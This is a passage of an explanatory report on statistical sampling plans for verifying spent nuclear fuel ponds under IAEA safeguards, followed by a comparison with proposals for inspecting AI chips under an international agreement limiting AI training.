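Krieger and colleagues took the detection thresholds from field trials and assumed that an instrument always detects a loss at or above its threshold and never detects a smaller one. They did not consider dummy rods that give off a signal like that of spent fuel.

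### Deriving the three sample sizes

The main example is a pond with 2,500 assemblies from a boiling water reactor. Each assembly has 96 rods and holds 2 kilograms of plutonium. The goal quantity is 8 kilograms, the amount in four assemblies, or 384 rods. The required detection probability is 90 percent, so β is 0.1.

Suppose the cheat takes the same number of rods, k, from every assembly he falsifies. He then has to falsify 384/k assemblies, rounded up. He wants k to be large, so that he has to falsify only a few. But if k reaches 29, which is 30 percent of 96, the camera will recognise the loss, and if he takes all 96 the viewer will too. Below each of these limits he gains by taking as many rods as he can, so inspectors have to plan for only three cases:

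| Rods taken from each assembly | Assemblies falsified | Instruments that recognise the loss | Checks needed with those instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14 | Tomograph | 379 |
| 95 | 5 | Tomograph, camera | 922 |
| 96 | 4 | Tomograph, camera, viewer | 1,094 |

The last column comes from the sample-size formula. For 14 falsified assemblies it gives 2,500 × (1 − 0.1^(1/14)) = 379.1, which rounds up to 380. The exact calculation gives 379.

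The plan follows by subtraction. The tomograph must cover every loss that the camera misses, so inspectors use it on 379 assemblies. The tomograph and the camera together must cover every loss that the viewer misses. That takes 922 checks, and the camera makes the remaining 543. All three instruments together must cover the complete emptying of assemblies, which leaves 172 checks for the viewer. In symbols, with n₁, n₂ and n₃ for the viewer, the camera and the tomograph, and r₂₈, r₉₅ and r₉₆ for the falsified assemblies in the three cases:

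n₃ ≥ N(1 − β^(1/r₂₈))

n₂ + n₃ ≥ N(1 − β^(1/r₉₅))

n₁ + n₂ + n₃ ≥ N(1 − β^(1/r₉₆))

Inspectors measure each sampled assembly with only one instrument. A tomograph measurement counts in all three lines because the tomograph also detects everything the cheaper instruments would.

Many plans satisfy these conditions. Krieger and colleagues choose the one with the fewest tomograph measurements, breaking ties by the fewest camera measurements and then by the fewest looks through the viewer. Mathematicians call this rule lexicographic because it ranks plans the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then the next. In general, such a rule can be wasteful, since it would accept a thousand extra camera measurements to avoid one tomograph measurement.

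In this problem it wastes nothing. Let a, b and c be the costs of one check with the viewer, the camera and the tomograph. The total cost is

a(n₁ + n₂ + n₃) + (b − a)(n₂ + n₃) + (c − b)n₃

The lexicographic plan makes each of the three sums as small as the conditions allow. It is therefore the cheapest plan whenever the tomograph costs more than the camera and the camera more than the viewer. The exact prices do not matter, as in the division of quick tests among strata.

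Prices can matter again when instruments detect a loss only some of the time. *SAMPLAN*, by Bevill, Binner and Norman, describes IAEA software that looks for the plan with the lowest overall cost, including inspection time, shipping fees, the burden on laboratories and disruption at the facility.

### Fifty-three hours

An experienced inspector would need about 53 hours to carry out the plan, and an inexperienced one about 62, not counting time to set up the equipment. Krieger and colleagues call both figures unrealistic and conclude that the plan may be infeasible. Fifty-three hours is nearly seven eight-hour days at a single pond, while IAEA inspectors spend an average of about eleven days a year at each site.

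The tomograph accounts for 44 of the 53 hours, the camera for nine, and the viewer for less than nine minutes. Speeding up the viewer checks would therefore save almost no time. Engineers have built a floating robot that carries a Cerenkov viewer across the pond, and *Exploring the Future of Robotic Applications for IAEA Safeguards Verification* describes it as a high-value addition to the inspectors' equipment. In this plan, the robot would do less than nine minutes of the work.

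Krieger and colleagues note that experienced inspectors have recently needed about two minutes per assembly with the camera, which would add nine hours. Orton, Parise and colleagues (2017), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency’s Experience Verifying Spent Fuel*, estimate a few seconds per assembly. Even if the camera took no time, the tomography would still take 44 hours.

Inspectors use the tomograph more than twice as often as the viewer because the viewer contributes so little. A cheat can defeat the viewer by leaving one rod in each assembly, and he then has to falsify only five assemblies instead of four. The viewer's 172 checks are the difference between the sample sizes for four and five falsified assemblies. Only the tomograph can detect a cheat who takes 28 rods from each assembly, and he needs to falsify only 14 assemblies.

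Over a third of all checks in the pond need the most accurate instrument, whereas inspectors in the uranium plant's feed stratum needed one accurate measurement for every five quick tests. The quick test in the uranium plant caught any loss above 20 percent, but a cheat can take 29 percent without the pond's camera detecting it. The pond also has far fewer falsified items, because four assemblies hold the whole goal quantity.

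The camera still saves a great deal of tomography. In another example there are 2,000 assemblies with 4 kilograms of plutonium each, so two assemblies hold the goal quantity. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors with the tomograph and the camera need 560 tomograph and 808 camera measurements. With the viewer instead of the camera, they need 1,072 tomograph measurements and 296 looks through the viewer. By the times given above, the camera plan takes 79 hours and the viewer plan takes 125.

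Accepting a lower detection probability saves more time. At 50 percent, the pond of 2,500 assemblies needs 121 tomograph measurements, 203 camera measurements and 74 looks through the viewer, which take about 17 hours in all.

### When the cheapest test drops out

Pressurized water reactors use larger assemblies. Krieger and colleagues consider a pond with 500 of them, each with 250 rods and 9 kilograms of plutonium. One assembly holds more than the goal quantity of 8 kilograms, so a cheat can get enough plutonium by taking 223 rods from a single assembly, leaving up to 27 in place.

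Emptying an assembly completely therefore gives him no advantage. To have a 90 percent chance of finding a single falsified assembly that still contains some rods, the inspector has to check 450 of the 500 assemblies with the tomograph or the camera. Those checks would also find a single empty assembly, so the plan doesn't use the viewer. It consists of 219 tomograph and 231 camera measurements and takes about 29 hours. For a 50 percent chance of detection, the plan is 80 tomograph and 170 camera measurements, again without the viewer, and takes about 12 hours.

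The figure of 219 tomograph measurements depends on rounding up the number of assemblies a cheat must falsify. He can take at most 74 rods from an assembly without alerting the camera. Three assemblies would give him 7.992 kilograms of plutonium, 8 grams short of the goal, so he would have to falsify four. If each assembly held 9.01 kilograms instead of 9, three would be enough, and inspectors would need 268 tomograph measurements. The inspection would take almost five hours longer, because the extra tomograph measurements would replace camera measurements. Nobody knows the plutonium content of spent fuel well enough to rely on a 10-gram difference, so a careful planner would use 268.

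### A limit on the slow measurements

An inspectorate short of time might fix the number of slow measurements in advance and use quick ones for the rest of the sample. Krieger and colleagues apply this to the pond with 4 kilograms of plutonium per assembly. Inspectors measure 20 assemblies with the tomograph and check the other 1,980 with the viewer.

Inspectors check every assembly, but the worst-case detection probability is about 2.8 percent by the paper's figure, or 3.0 percent when recomputed from its formula. In that case, the cheat takes 95 rods from each of two assemblies and the last few from a third, or 64 rods from each of three. All three assemblies still glow, so they pass the viewer check, and each has a 1 percent chance of being among the 20 checked with the tomograph.

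The inspection is weakest against a cheat who takes the most rods from each assembly that the cheap test would miss, because that theft involves the fewest assemblies. A cheat who took only one rod from each of 192 assemblies would run an 87 percent risk that at least one of them was among the 20.

More quick checks wouldn't help, because the viewer already checks every assembly the tomograph doesn't. Using the camera instead of the viewer on all 1,980 of those assemblies would take 33 hours. The cheat would then take 28 rods from each of seven assemblies, and the chance of catching him would be about 7 percent. With only 20 tomograph measurements, no use of the other two instruments can raise that chance further.

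A more balanced plan with the same kind of limit also does badly. In the pond of 2,500 assemblies, 25 measurements with the tomograph, 65 with the camera and 10 with the viewer give a 13 percent probability of detecting a cheat who takes 28 rods from each of 14 assemblies. If the cheat took one more rod from each, the camera would also detect the loss, and the probability would be about 40 percent.

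Avenhaus, Canty and Krieger, in the ESARDA bulletin (2022), start from the available effort instead of a required detection probability. They argue that fixed levels such as 0.9 can hardly be justified formally. They treat the inspection as a game in which the operator weighs the gain from cheating against the consequences of getting caught. The inspector divides a fixed total effort among several facilities, and this division determines the detection probabilities. Above a certain total effort, the operator's best choice is to behave legally.

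They apply the model to stores of spent fuel. Deterring the operator takes more effort if one fuel element contains the goal quantity than if he needs two. Their approach makes it defensible to limit inspection effort, but inspectors still have to calculate the resulting detection probability and decide whether it would deter the operator.

### A cheat who takes unequal amounts

In the three-step calculation, the cheat takes the same number of rods from every falsified assembly. The IAEA usually bases its sampling plans on this equal-diversion assumption. It simplifies the mathematics because the number of rods taken per assembly determines how many assemblies the cheat must falsify.

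A real cheat can mix methods. Krieger and colleagues test one mixture on a pond of 2,000 assemblies with 2 kilograms each. For a detection probability of 50 percent, the rule gives 97 measurements with the tomograph, 162 with the camera and 59 with the viewer. The cheat takes 30 rods from each of 10 assemblies and 4 rods from each of 21, which adds up to exactly 384 rods.

The original calculation gave a detection probability of 0.91 if inspectors draw the tomograph's sample first, and 0.85 if they draw the camera's sample first. In *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification* (2021), Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, including Krieger, simulated the inspection thousands of times and got 0.91 in either order. They traced the lower figure to a mistake in the formula. After the camera's sample, it counted only the assemblies with 4 missing rods as still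 recognisable by the tomograph, and left out the 10 with 30 missing rods.

They also proved that the order never matters, whatever the size of the pond and the samples. This is because inspectors could assign the instruments to random assemblies on the declared inventory before going to the pond, and the order in which they then worked through the list would not change which assemblies got which instrument.

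The corrected result of 0.91 is well above the 0.5 for which the inspectors planned. This is weak evidence about the equal-diversion assumption, because the mixture is a poor strategy for the cheat. In it he falsifies 31 assemblies, any of which the tomograph would recognise. Krieger and colleagues did not settle whether equal diversion is always the worst case.

It isn't, and their own pond provides a counterexample. The cheat could take 95 rods from each of four assemblies and 4 rods from a fifth, again 384 in all. He escapes if the camera and the tomograph both miss the four assemblies and the tomograph also misses the fifth. This has a probability of about 0.55, so the plan detects him about 45 percent of the time instead of 50. In the pond of 2,500 assemblies, the same theft lowers the detection probability from 90 to about 87 percent.

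The gap comes from rounding. Under equal diversion, a cheat who takes 95 rods per assembly has to falsify five assemblies, since four would leave him 4 rods short. The planner then expects five assemblies with 95 rods missing from each, a total of 475, which is 91 more than the cheat needs. A cheat who is free to vary the amounts takes only 4 rods from the fifth assembly, a loss the camera can't recognise.

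Planners could close this gap by leaving the number of falsified assemblies unrounded, using 384/95 (4.04) instead of 5 and 384/28 (13.7) instead of 14. An assembly from which the cheat takes k rods then escapes detection with a probability of at most about β^(k/384). The exponents add up to one however he spreads the 384 rods, as they did for a theft spread over several strata. For the pond of 2,500 assemblies at 90 percent, the plan needs 387 measurements with the tomograph, 699 with the camera and 9 with the viewer, and takes about 57 hours instead of 53.

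The assumption has problems besides rounding. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, by researchers at the IAEA and several American institutions, tested it in a simulation with realistic measurement errors, and the results suggested "significant complexity" in how effective partial-defect measurements are. Joyce and colleagues point out that there is not yet a systematic way to search through unequal diversions. With equal diversion, one graph shows the detection probability for every possible number of falsified items, so the lowest point is easy to find, but a single graph can't cover all the possibilities when several groups of items are each missing a different amount.

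### Two kinds of fuel in one pond

A pond usually contains fuel of different ages and plutonium contents. In an example by Krieger and colleagues, one stratum has 217 assemblies with 1.5 kilograms of plutonium each, and the other has 297 with 3 kilograms each. Planning each stratum separately for 90 percent gives 24 tomograph and 45 camera measurements in the lighter stratum, and 61 and 98 in the heavier one.

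If the cheat takes 2 kilograms from the lighter stratum and 6 from the heavier, the chance of detecting him falls to 88.1 percent. In the heavier stratum he empties two assemblies, and the inspectors have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one of them. In the lighter stratum he takes 28 rods from each of five assemblies, and the inspectors have a 45 percent chance of finding at least one of those. The probability that he goes undetected in both strata is 0.215 × 0.553, or 0.119.

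This seems to contradict Avenhaus and Canty's result that a cheat gains nothing by dividing the theft among strata, but their argument lets the number of falsified items take any value, and here it is a small whole number. To get the goal quantity of 8 kilograms from the heavier stratum alone, the cheat would have to empty 2.67 assemblies, so the planner counts three. To get 6 kilograms he needs exactly two, so he obtains three quarters of the goal quantity with two thirds of the falsifications the inspectors planned for.

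Three more tomograph measurements, three more with the camera and one more look through the viewer in each stratum bring the plan to 90 percent for every division of the theft into whole kilograms, and take only about 50 minutes. The plan still falls slightly short, at 89.8 percent, if the cheat takes 4.5 kilograms from the lighter stratum and 3.5 from the heavier. Krieger and colleagues found the larger samples by adding a constant to the separate plans, and they think a better search would probably find a shorter plan.

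*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) made the search more general. In its example with four plutonium strata, the separate plans had at least a 90.8 percent chance of detecting the theft of 8 kilograms from any single stratum. The chance fell to 84.6 percent for the hardest-to-detect combination of thefts that the search found. The strata were small, with 7 to 94 items, and a single item in one of them held more than the goal quantity.

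In another of their examples, an enrichment plant holds cylinders of enriched uranium with 60 kilograms of uranium-235 in each, and the goal quantity is 75 kilograms. A cheat who uses only these cylinders has to tamper with at least two. His best plan is to take almost everything from one cylinder and the remaining fifth of the goal quantity from depleted uranium, which lowers the detection probability to 11.2 percent. The lowest detection probability for any of the three strata alone is 13.2 percent, for natural uranium, which this plan doesn't use.

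Trying every combination on a fine grid quickly becomes too slow as the number of strata grows. Bevill and colleagues instead combined the strata two at a time, and after each step kept only the combinations that could still be the cheat's best choice. For the enrichment plant, this gave the same answer in less than 0.3 seconds instead of 15.

### How sharp the thresholds are

The sample sizes depend heavily on the assumed thresholds, as Krieger and colleagues emphasise. They suggested studying a camera that detects losses of 10 percent and a viewer that detects losses of 50 percent. Applying their rule to the pond of 2,500 assemblies, with an experienced inspector, gives the following plans:

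| Thresholds | Viewer | Camera | Tomograph | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer 100 percent, camera 30 percent (as above) | 172 | 543 | 379 | 53 |
| Viewer 50 percent, camera 30 percent | 530 | 185 | 379 | 48 |
| Viewer 100 percent, camera 10 percent | 172 | 792 | 130 | 29 |
| Viewer 100 percent, camera 50 percent | 172 | 358 | 564 | 72 |

A better viewer saves about five hours by replacing camera measurements, while a better camera saves almost half the time by replacing tomography. The number of tomograph measurements depends only on the camera's threshold, since the tomograph has to cover whatever the camera misses.

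The last row may be the most realistic. Writing in the ESARDA bulletin, Branger and colleagues at Uppsala University describe the camera as a way to check whether 50 percent or more of an assembly has been diverted. Inspectors compare the measured light with a prediction based on the operator's data about the fuel, and the prediction can be wrong. For about 300 assemblies that had cooled for only two to five years, the typical deviation was 20.7 percent. The software ignored the light that electrons leaving the rods produce directly in the water, which was 10 to 40 percent of the total. Including this light reduced the deviation to 11.6 percent. Even so, a camera with errors of this size will sometimes miss a 30 percent loss.

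Detection also depends on where the missing rods are. According to simulations in *Combining DCVD Measurements At Different Alignments For Enhanced Partial Defect Detection Performance*, the camera is more sensitive near the centre of an assembly than at its edges, which the lifting handle covers in fuel from pressurized water reactors. Also measuring at the edges makes the camera better at finding replaced rods there, but takes more time.

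The tomograph has the opposite weakness. The IAEA reports that in field tests the instrument could detect a single missing rod in several types of commercial fuel. Virta, Bubba and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Passive Gamma Emission Tomography image quality in the central region*, used measurements of 101 assemblies at Finnish power plants to examine how clearly the images separated empty positions from filled ones. For fuel from boiling water reactors, measured in 2021, the separation was at least three standard deviations in every assembly. For fuel from the Soviet-designed reactors at Loviisa, measured in 2020, it was less than one standard deviation in a quarter of the assemblies. In the three worst cases, the empty channel at the centre looked brighter than the rods around it. They sharpened the images partly by restricting the measurement to a narrower range of gamma-ray energies,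 which removes many scattered rays.

The sampling plan can work even with poor images of single rods. A cheat who takes one rod from each assembly has to falsify 384 assemblies, and a sample of 379 will contain about 58 of them. To keep the detection probability at 90 percent, the tomograph needs to detect a single missing rod only about 4 percent of the time. If he takes 14 rods from each assembly, it has to detect the loss about half the time. It has to be nearly perfect only for losses of around 28 rods, which should be much easier to see, unless the cheat can choose all 28 from places where the images are poor.

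Dummy rods are a more serious gap in the analysis. The tomograph must use the same data to estimate how strongly each rod emits gamma rays and how strongly it absorbs them. According to *Singular Stability Estimates for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2026), mathematicians have not yet shown that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the image when an assembly contains a rod that emits nothing, such as a fresh fuel rod. A dummy that emits the right amount of radiation would be even harder to find, and the plan has no better instrument to use if the tomograph misses it.

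Finland intends to examine every spent-fuel assembly, rather than a sample, before putting the fuel into its deep repository at Olkiluoto, where nobody will be able to measure it again. Heikkilä, Heikkinen and colleagues (2026) describe this examination of the fuel's radiation in *Robust Model-Based Iteration for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography*. They used a neural network to speed up the reconstruction of the images, which reached the same quality in about a third of the usual number of steps. At seven minutes each, tomography of all 2,500 assemblies in the pond would take 292 hours, five and a half times as long as the sampling plan, but an operator who sends fuel to a repository can spread the measurements over years.

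## Proposals to inspect AI chips under an international agreement

Every nuclear sampling plan starts from a declared inventory and a goal quantity. Researchers who want similar inspections for AI chips have described the inventory in some detail, but most haven't chosen a goal quantity, which is needed to calculate how many chips to check.

Interest in inspecting chips comes from proposals to limit how developers train AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters, usually using large amounts of data, and researchers measure its scale in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. A state that accepted a limit on training would want evidence that its rivals were keeping to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for focusing on hardware, which are that large training runs need physical sites that draw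 a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and FLOP are a rough measure of what a model can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, adds that chips are easier to account for than electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space.

### What inspectors would need to know

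Baker and colleagues say inspectors must verify three things: that the declared uses of chips are true and comply with the rules, that nobody is secretly using declared chips for something else, and that no large group of undeclared chips exists. Checking a declared inventory helps mainly with undeclared chips, because a state could build a hidden site with chips taken from declared sites.

To rule that out, inspectors need to know that the declared chips exist, are where the state says they are, are the stated model and have not been modified. A missing chip may be in use elsewhere. A chip of the wrong model may be a cheap substitute used to hide a missing one, and a modified chip may evade the monitoring the agreement requires.

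As in the nuclear case, inspectors who sample from the list will not find chips that were never on it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that inspectors could reliably find hidden data centers, since a state could probably conceal a site with 5,000 AI chips. They prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards, and they count fewer than 20 facilities that make the most advanced ones.

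### A treaty with a register of chips

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

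The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU. Any connected or co-located group of chips above 16 units must be in a declared facility. Sixteen units cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state submits a register of these chips within 120 days and updates it at least every 90 days. The register lists their location, type, quantity and connections, and their serial numbers where available.

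Other rules keep the register accurate between updates. A state must give 14 days' notice before it moves chips, and the coalition's technical body must approve the move. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors have overseen their destruction, so that a state can't write off good chips as scrap and take them elsewhere.

The draft provides for continuous verification inside declared facilities. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these methods can't show that chips are staying within the rules, the operator has to switch the chips off. The draft does not state what share of the chips inspectors should check against the register, or how many missing chips they should be able to detect.

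Cameras can reduce the need for repeated checks, much as seals do in nuclear stores. Once an inspector has matched a chip to the register, an unbroken recording is evidence that it hasn't moved. But inspectors still have to make the first match, and repeat it wherever a camera has failed, so they have to decide how to sample the chips at least once for every site.

The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected sites, at most 20 a year in each state, with access within 24 hours. Each inspection needs the consensus of the coalition's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft lets both use their intelligence services, but that is a weaker safeguard than a right to enter.

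Scher and colleagues want authorities to start with the largest sites, monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the rest, although the treaty text gives states only 120 days to declare them all. Because most chips are in a few large facilities, inspectors could cover most of the stock quickly. Owners of clusters below 1,000 units would have to move their chips into larger monitored sites, though they could keep using them remotely.

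### Random samples of declared chips

Scher and Thiergart propose a simpler routine that needs no new technology. States report which data centers hold AI chips, count the chips and keep a registry. Inspectors then visit to check that "a random sample of the expected chips" is present. This is broadly the nuclear procedure, but Scher and Thiergart don't specify the sample size or the interval between visits. If visits would be too infrequent to catch chips being removed and returned, they suggest cameras and controls at the exits.

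Scher and Thiergart list several checks that inspectors could make on a visit. Inspectors would count the chips and match their unique identifiers, which Scher and Thiergart consider feasible in less than a year. If the chips had monitoring features, inspectors would also look for signs of tampering. They could also compare a site's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips.

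Like the D statistic in the uranium plant, the power comparison pools many items into one measurement, and it has the same weakness. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. If the comparison had a standard deviation of 1 percent, the smallest loss it could reliably detect would be 3.29 standard deviations, or about 3,300 chips. The real error could well be larger. Scher and Thiergart warn that the comparison is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones.

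Baker and colleagues would instead have inspectors verify the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, using visits, perhaps cameras, and identifiers that are hard to forge. If inspectors drew the sample from factory records, they could ask an owner to produce a particular chip, and a missing chip would be an anomaly even if every declared site matched its list. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to trace because their histories would have to be reconstructed. Baker and colleagues don't give a sample size for this check either.

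Baker and colleagues come closest to dividing effort between cheap and costly tests when they discuss monitoring devices, which are sensors and network taps that would sit beside the accelerators and record power use or data traffic. The inspected state would fear that these devices were built for spying or sabotage, so Baker and colleagues suggest that it physically scan them and take apart a random sample. This is a nested plan, but it gives no numbers and covers the inspectors' equipment rather than the accelerators.

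Scher and Thiergart also suggest that, if an agreement required chips to contain monitoring features, inspectors at factories might have to confirm that a few randomly selected new chips matched the approved design. They do not specify how many chips to select or what cheaper test would cover the rest.

| Proposal | Checks on declared chips | How often | Share of chips | Split between cheap and costly tests |
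|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Register with serial numbers, resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements | Continuous, with a new register every 90 days | Not set | Left open |
| Scher and Thiergart | Count, identifiers, signs of tampering, power comparison | Not set | A random sample of unstated size | Left open |
| Baker and colleagues | Location and owner of each sampled chip, from factory to destruction | Not set | A random sample of unstated size | Only for monitoring devices, without numbers |

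### Comparisons with the IAEA

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses whether each of 24 IAEA tools has an AI counterpart, how feasible it is technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could be ready. The paper does not cover whether to create an "IAEA for AI", an often-discussed idea that critics often reject because AI differs from nuclear technology and states play a different role in it.

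The tool closest to chip inspection is the physical inventory listing, an itemised report of all the nuclear material at a facility. Krawec's counterpart is a hardware inventory report, in which a developer or data-center operator would confidentially list its chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment for a central authority. She rates the report's present feasibility as low because no authority has the power to demand it. She rates a public database of news, patents and shipping records as highly feasible because independent researchers could build one without permission.

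Krawec maps the declaration, but a sampling plan has to test whether it is true. Chips have an advantage over nuclear material here because they come in whole numbers. Their books should balance exactly, so a discrepancy of even one chip is real, whereas measurement errors keep a nuclear plant's books from ever balancing exactly. Counting can therefore detect much smaller losses than a power measurement can, provided that each counted item really is the chip on the list.

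Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. A meter built into the chip to count its operations, for example, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread through the world's stock of chips. He argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident, as the IAEA's equipment does, but needn't make it impossible.

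Baker and colleagues point out that if a chip's security features are only tamper-evident, inspectors have to examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. A treaty that relies more on features inside the chip therefore needs more physical inspection of sampled chips.

### Choosing a goal quantity for compute

AI has no counterpart to the IAEA's significant quantity, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and deliberately set a low limit of 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the amount used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025.

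A limit in FLOP doesn't correspond to a fixed number of chips, because a cheat with fewer chips can run them for longer. A stolen quantity of plutonium, by contrast, doesn't grow with time. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, at a realistic utilisation of 50 percent, would take about 731 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly 11,700 chip-days, so 130 chips could finish in 90 days and 390 in 30 days.

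The sample-size formula converts each of these into a share of the declared inventory. The shares below give a 90 percent chance of detection, assuming inspectors recognise every missing or substituted chip they select.

| Basis for the goal quantity | Chips (r) | Share to check |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest cluster above the draft treaty's threshold of 16 | 17 | 12.7 percent |
| 10^24 FLOP in a year | 33 | 6.7 percent |
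| 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 130 | 1.8 percent |
| 10^24 FLOP in 30 days | 390 | 0.59 percent |
| A hidden site of 5,000 chips | 5,000 | 0.046 percent |

Inspectors who want to detect the loss of one small cluster have to check about 275 times as many chips as inspectors who are concerned only with a site of 5,000 chips.

Suppose inspectors come every 90 days and check 1.8 percent of the chips each time. A cheat who takes only 65 chips needs 180 days and must escape two inspections. His chance of escaping each one is the square root of 0.1, about 0.32, so his chance of escaping both is again 0.1. If the chips stay missing and inspectors draw a fresh sample on each visit, the cheat gains nothing by going slowly, just as he would gain nothing by spreading a diversion across strata in a nuclear plant.

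A cheat who takes 1,000 chips just after a visit finishes the training run in 12 days. The next inspection will almost certainly reveal the loss, but two and a half months too late to prevent the training. More frequent visits would shorten that delay with little extra checking. Inspectors who came every 30 days would need to check only 0.59 percent of the chips each time, and either schedule comes to about 7 percent of the inventory a year. Travel costs would rise, however, and even monthly visits would be too slow to stop a cheat with 1,000 chips. This is a good argument for the cameras and exit controls in the proposals, with sampling used to check whether they have worked.

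Baker and colleagues prefer a much larger goal. They limit their study to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and think a practical threshold might be higher still. Smaller thresholds would intrude on ordinary computing, and methods based on sampling may not reliably distinguish small violations from statistical noise. The problem of noise applies more to estimates of what chips have computed than to a count of chips, where one confirmed absence is enough to show a discrepancy.

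A stronger reason for a large goal is that many chips may already be unregistered. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A state with access to even a small part of that stock would not need to steal 130 chips from a declared site. Baker and colleagues argue that a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected, so an inspection regime is about as strong as its weakest part. Inspecting very large samples of declared chips would add little until authorities have traced most of the undeclared ones.

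The goal quantity would also shrink over time. Each year, developers have needed about a third as many operations as the year before to train a model of a given ability, according to an estimate that the draft treaty and Scher and Thiergart both use. If that continued, the goal quantity would fall from 130 chips to 44 after one year and 15 after two, and the share to check on each quarterly visit would rise from 1.8 to 5.1 and then to 14 percent. Faster chips would reduce the goal quantity further, because one missing accelerator that does the work of four H100s counts as four missing chips. The significant quantity for plutonium, by contrast, has stayed at eight kilograms through decades of safeguards.

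Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to ban research that would make training more efficient, probably the most contentious part of their treaty. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models and give others time to prepare defences before the same abilities became cheap.

A goal quantity also has to apply to a state's whole inventory, and perhaps to several states together, because developers can already train one model across several data centers. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run that uses 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites, with 5,000 at each, and think a state would accept 30 percent higher costs to avoid detection. As with the strata of a nuclear plant, inspectors would have to check the same share of chips at every site. Baker and colleagues suggest that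 owners of small quantities might be exempt, but a state could then quietly collect 1,600 chips from 100 exempt owners with 16 each.

### Commercial and military secrets

A data center may hold a company's most valuable property, its trained models, along with users' private data and perhaps military work. States and companies would worry that inspectors could steal some of it.

Baker and colleagues reply that a list of who owns which chips is much less sensitive than a record of what the chips did. An enemy could use such a list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. For decades, representatives of the inspected state have accompanied nuclear arms control inspectors throughout their visits. The draft treaty would also let sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and admit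 fewer foreign inspectors, although Scher and colleagues concede that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

These replies are convincing for an escorted inspector who reads serial numbers and counts servers, since that requires no access to software or data. They are less convincing for tests that involve connecting equipment to an accelerator or taking the accelerator away. They also don't settle what happens at a military site that refuses entry, where the exemption would create the kind of neglected stratum that a cheat looks for.

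### Millions of chips

Sampling only partly solves the problem of scale. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023, and its sales have grown rapidly since. If the goal quantity is fixed, the number of checks grows with the stock of chips. For a state with 1 million chips, each quarterly round would require about 17,600 checks with a goal quantity of 130 chips, or about 460 with a goal quantity of 5,000.

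The number of sites is easier to manage. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, only some of which hold AI chips. IAEA inspectors already cover more than twice that many locations a year. The draft treaty's low threshold would add many smaller sites, so its drafters want to move small clusters into large facilities. Scher and Thiergart still expect that monitoring will have to reach more and smaller sites as training becomes more efficient and easier to distribute.

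### No physical trace of what a chip computed

The main difference from nuclear safeguards is that an AI chip looks the same whatever it has calculated. Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment and so learn something about what the plant has done to it, but finding a chip in its rack shows only that it is there, even if it was used for a forbidden training run throughout the previous month.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit made an early proposal for monitoring large training runs. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of its memory, which during training contains part of the model. The developer would keep a record of the data and settings behind every run. Inspectors could repeat short segments of the run in a data center that both sides trusted and check whether the recorded training led to the saved snapshots.

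With snapshots, inspectors can use the sample-size formula to look for misuse as well as theft. For misuse, the falsified items in the formula are the chips that took part in an undeclared run, even if they are still in their racks. If 390 of a site's 10,000 chips took part, inspectors would need snapshots from 59 chips to have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. Detecting the run would also require that chip's snapshot to be genuine and inspectors to recognise what it contained.

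It is hard to guarantee that snapshots are genuine. Baker and colleagues report several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the security features of leading companies' chips, and they doubt that current AI chips would withstand a determined state. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data center trusted by both sides would take one to six years to arrange. They also note that a developer might split one large run into many small ones to keep each below the limit.

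Other methods avoid reading the chip's memory. One is to divide accelerators into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones between groups. The slow connections would be enough for a finished model to answer users in text, but not for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the cabling by sight and with cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods available soon, though better techniques for distributed training could weaken it, and the slow connections might also prevent permitted work with images or video.

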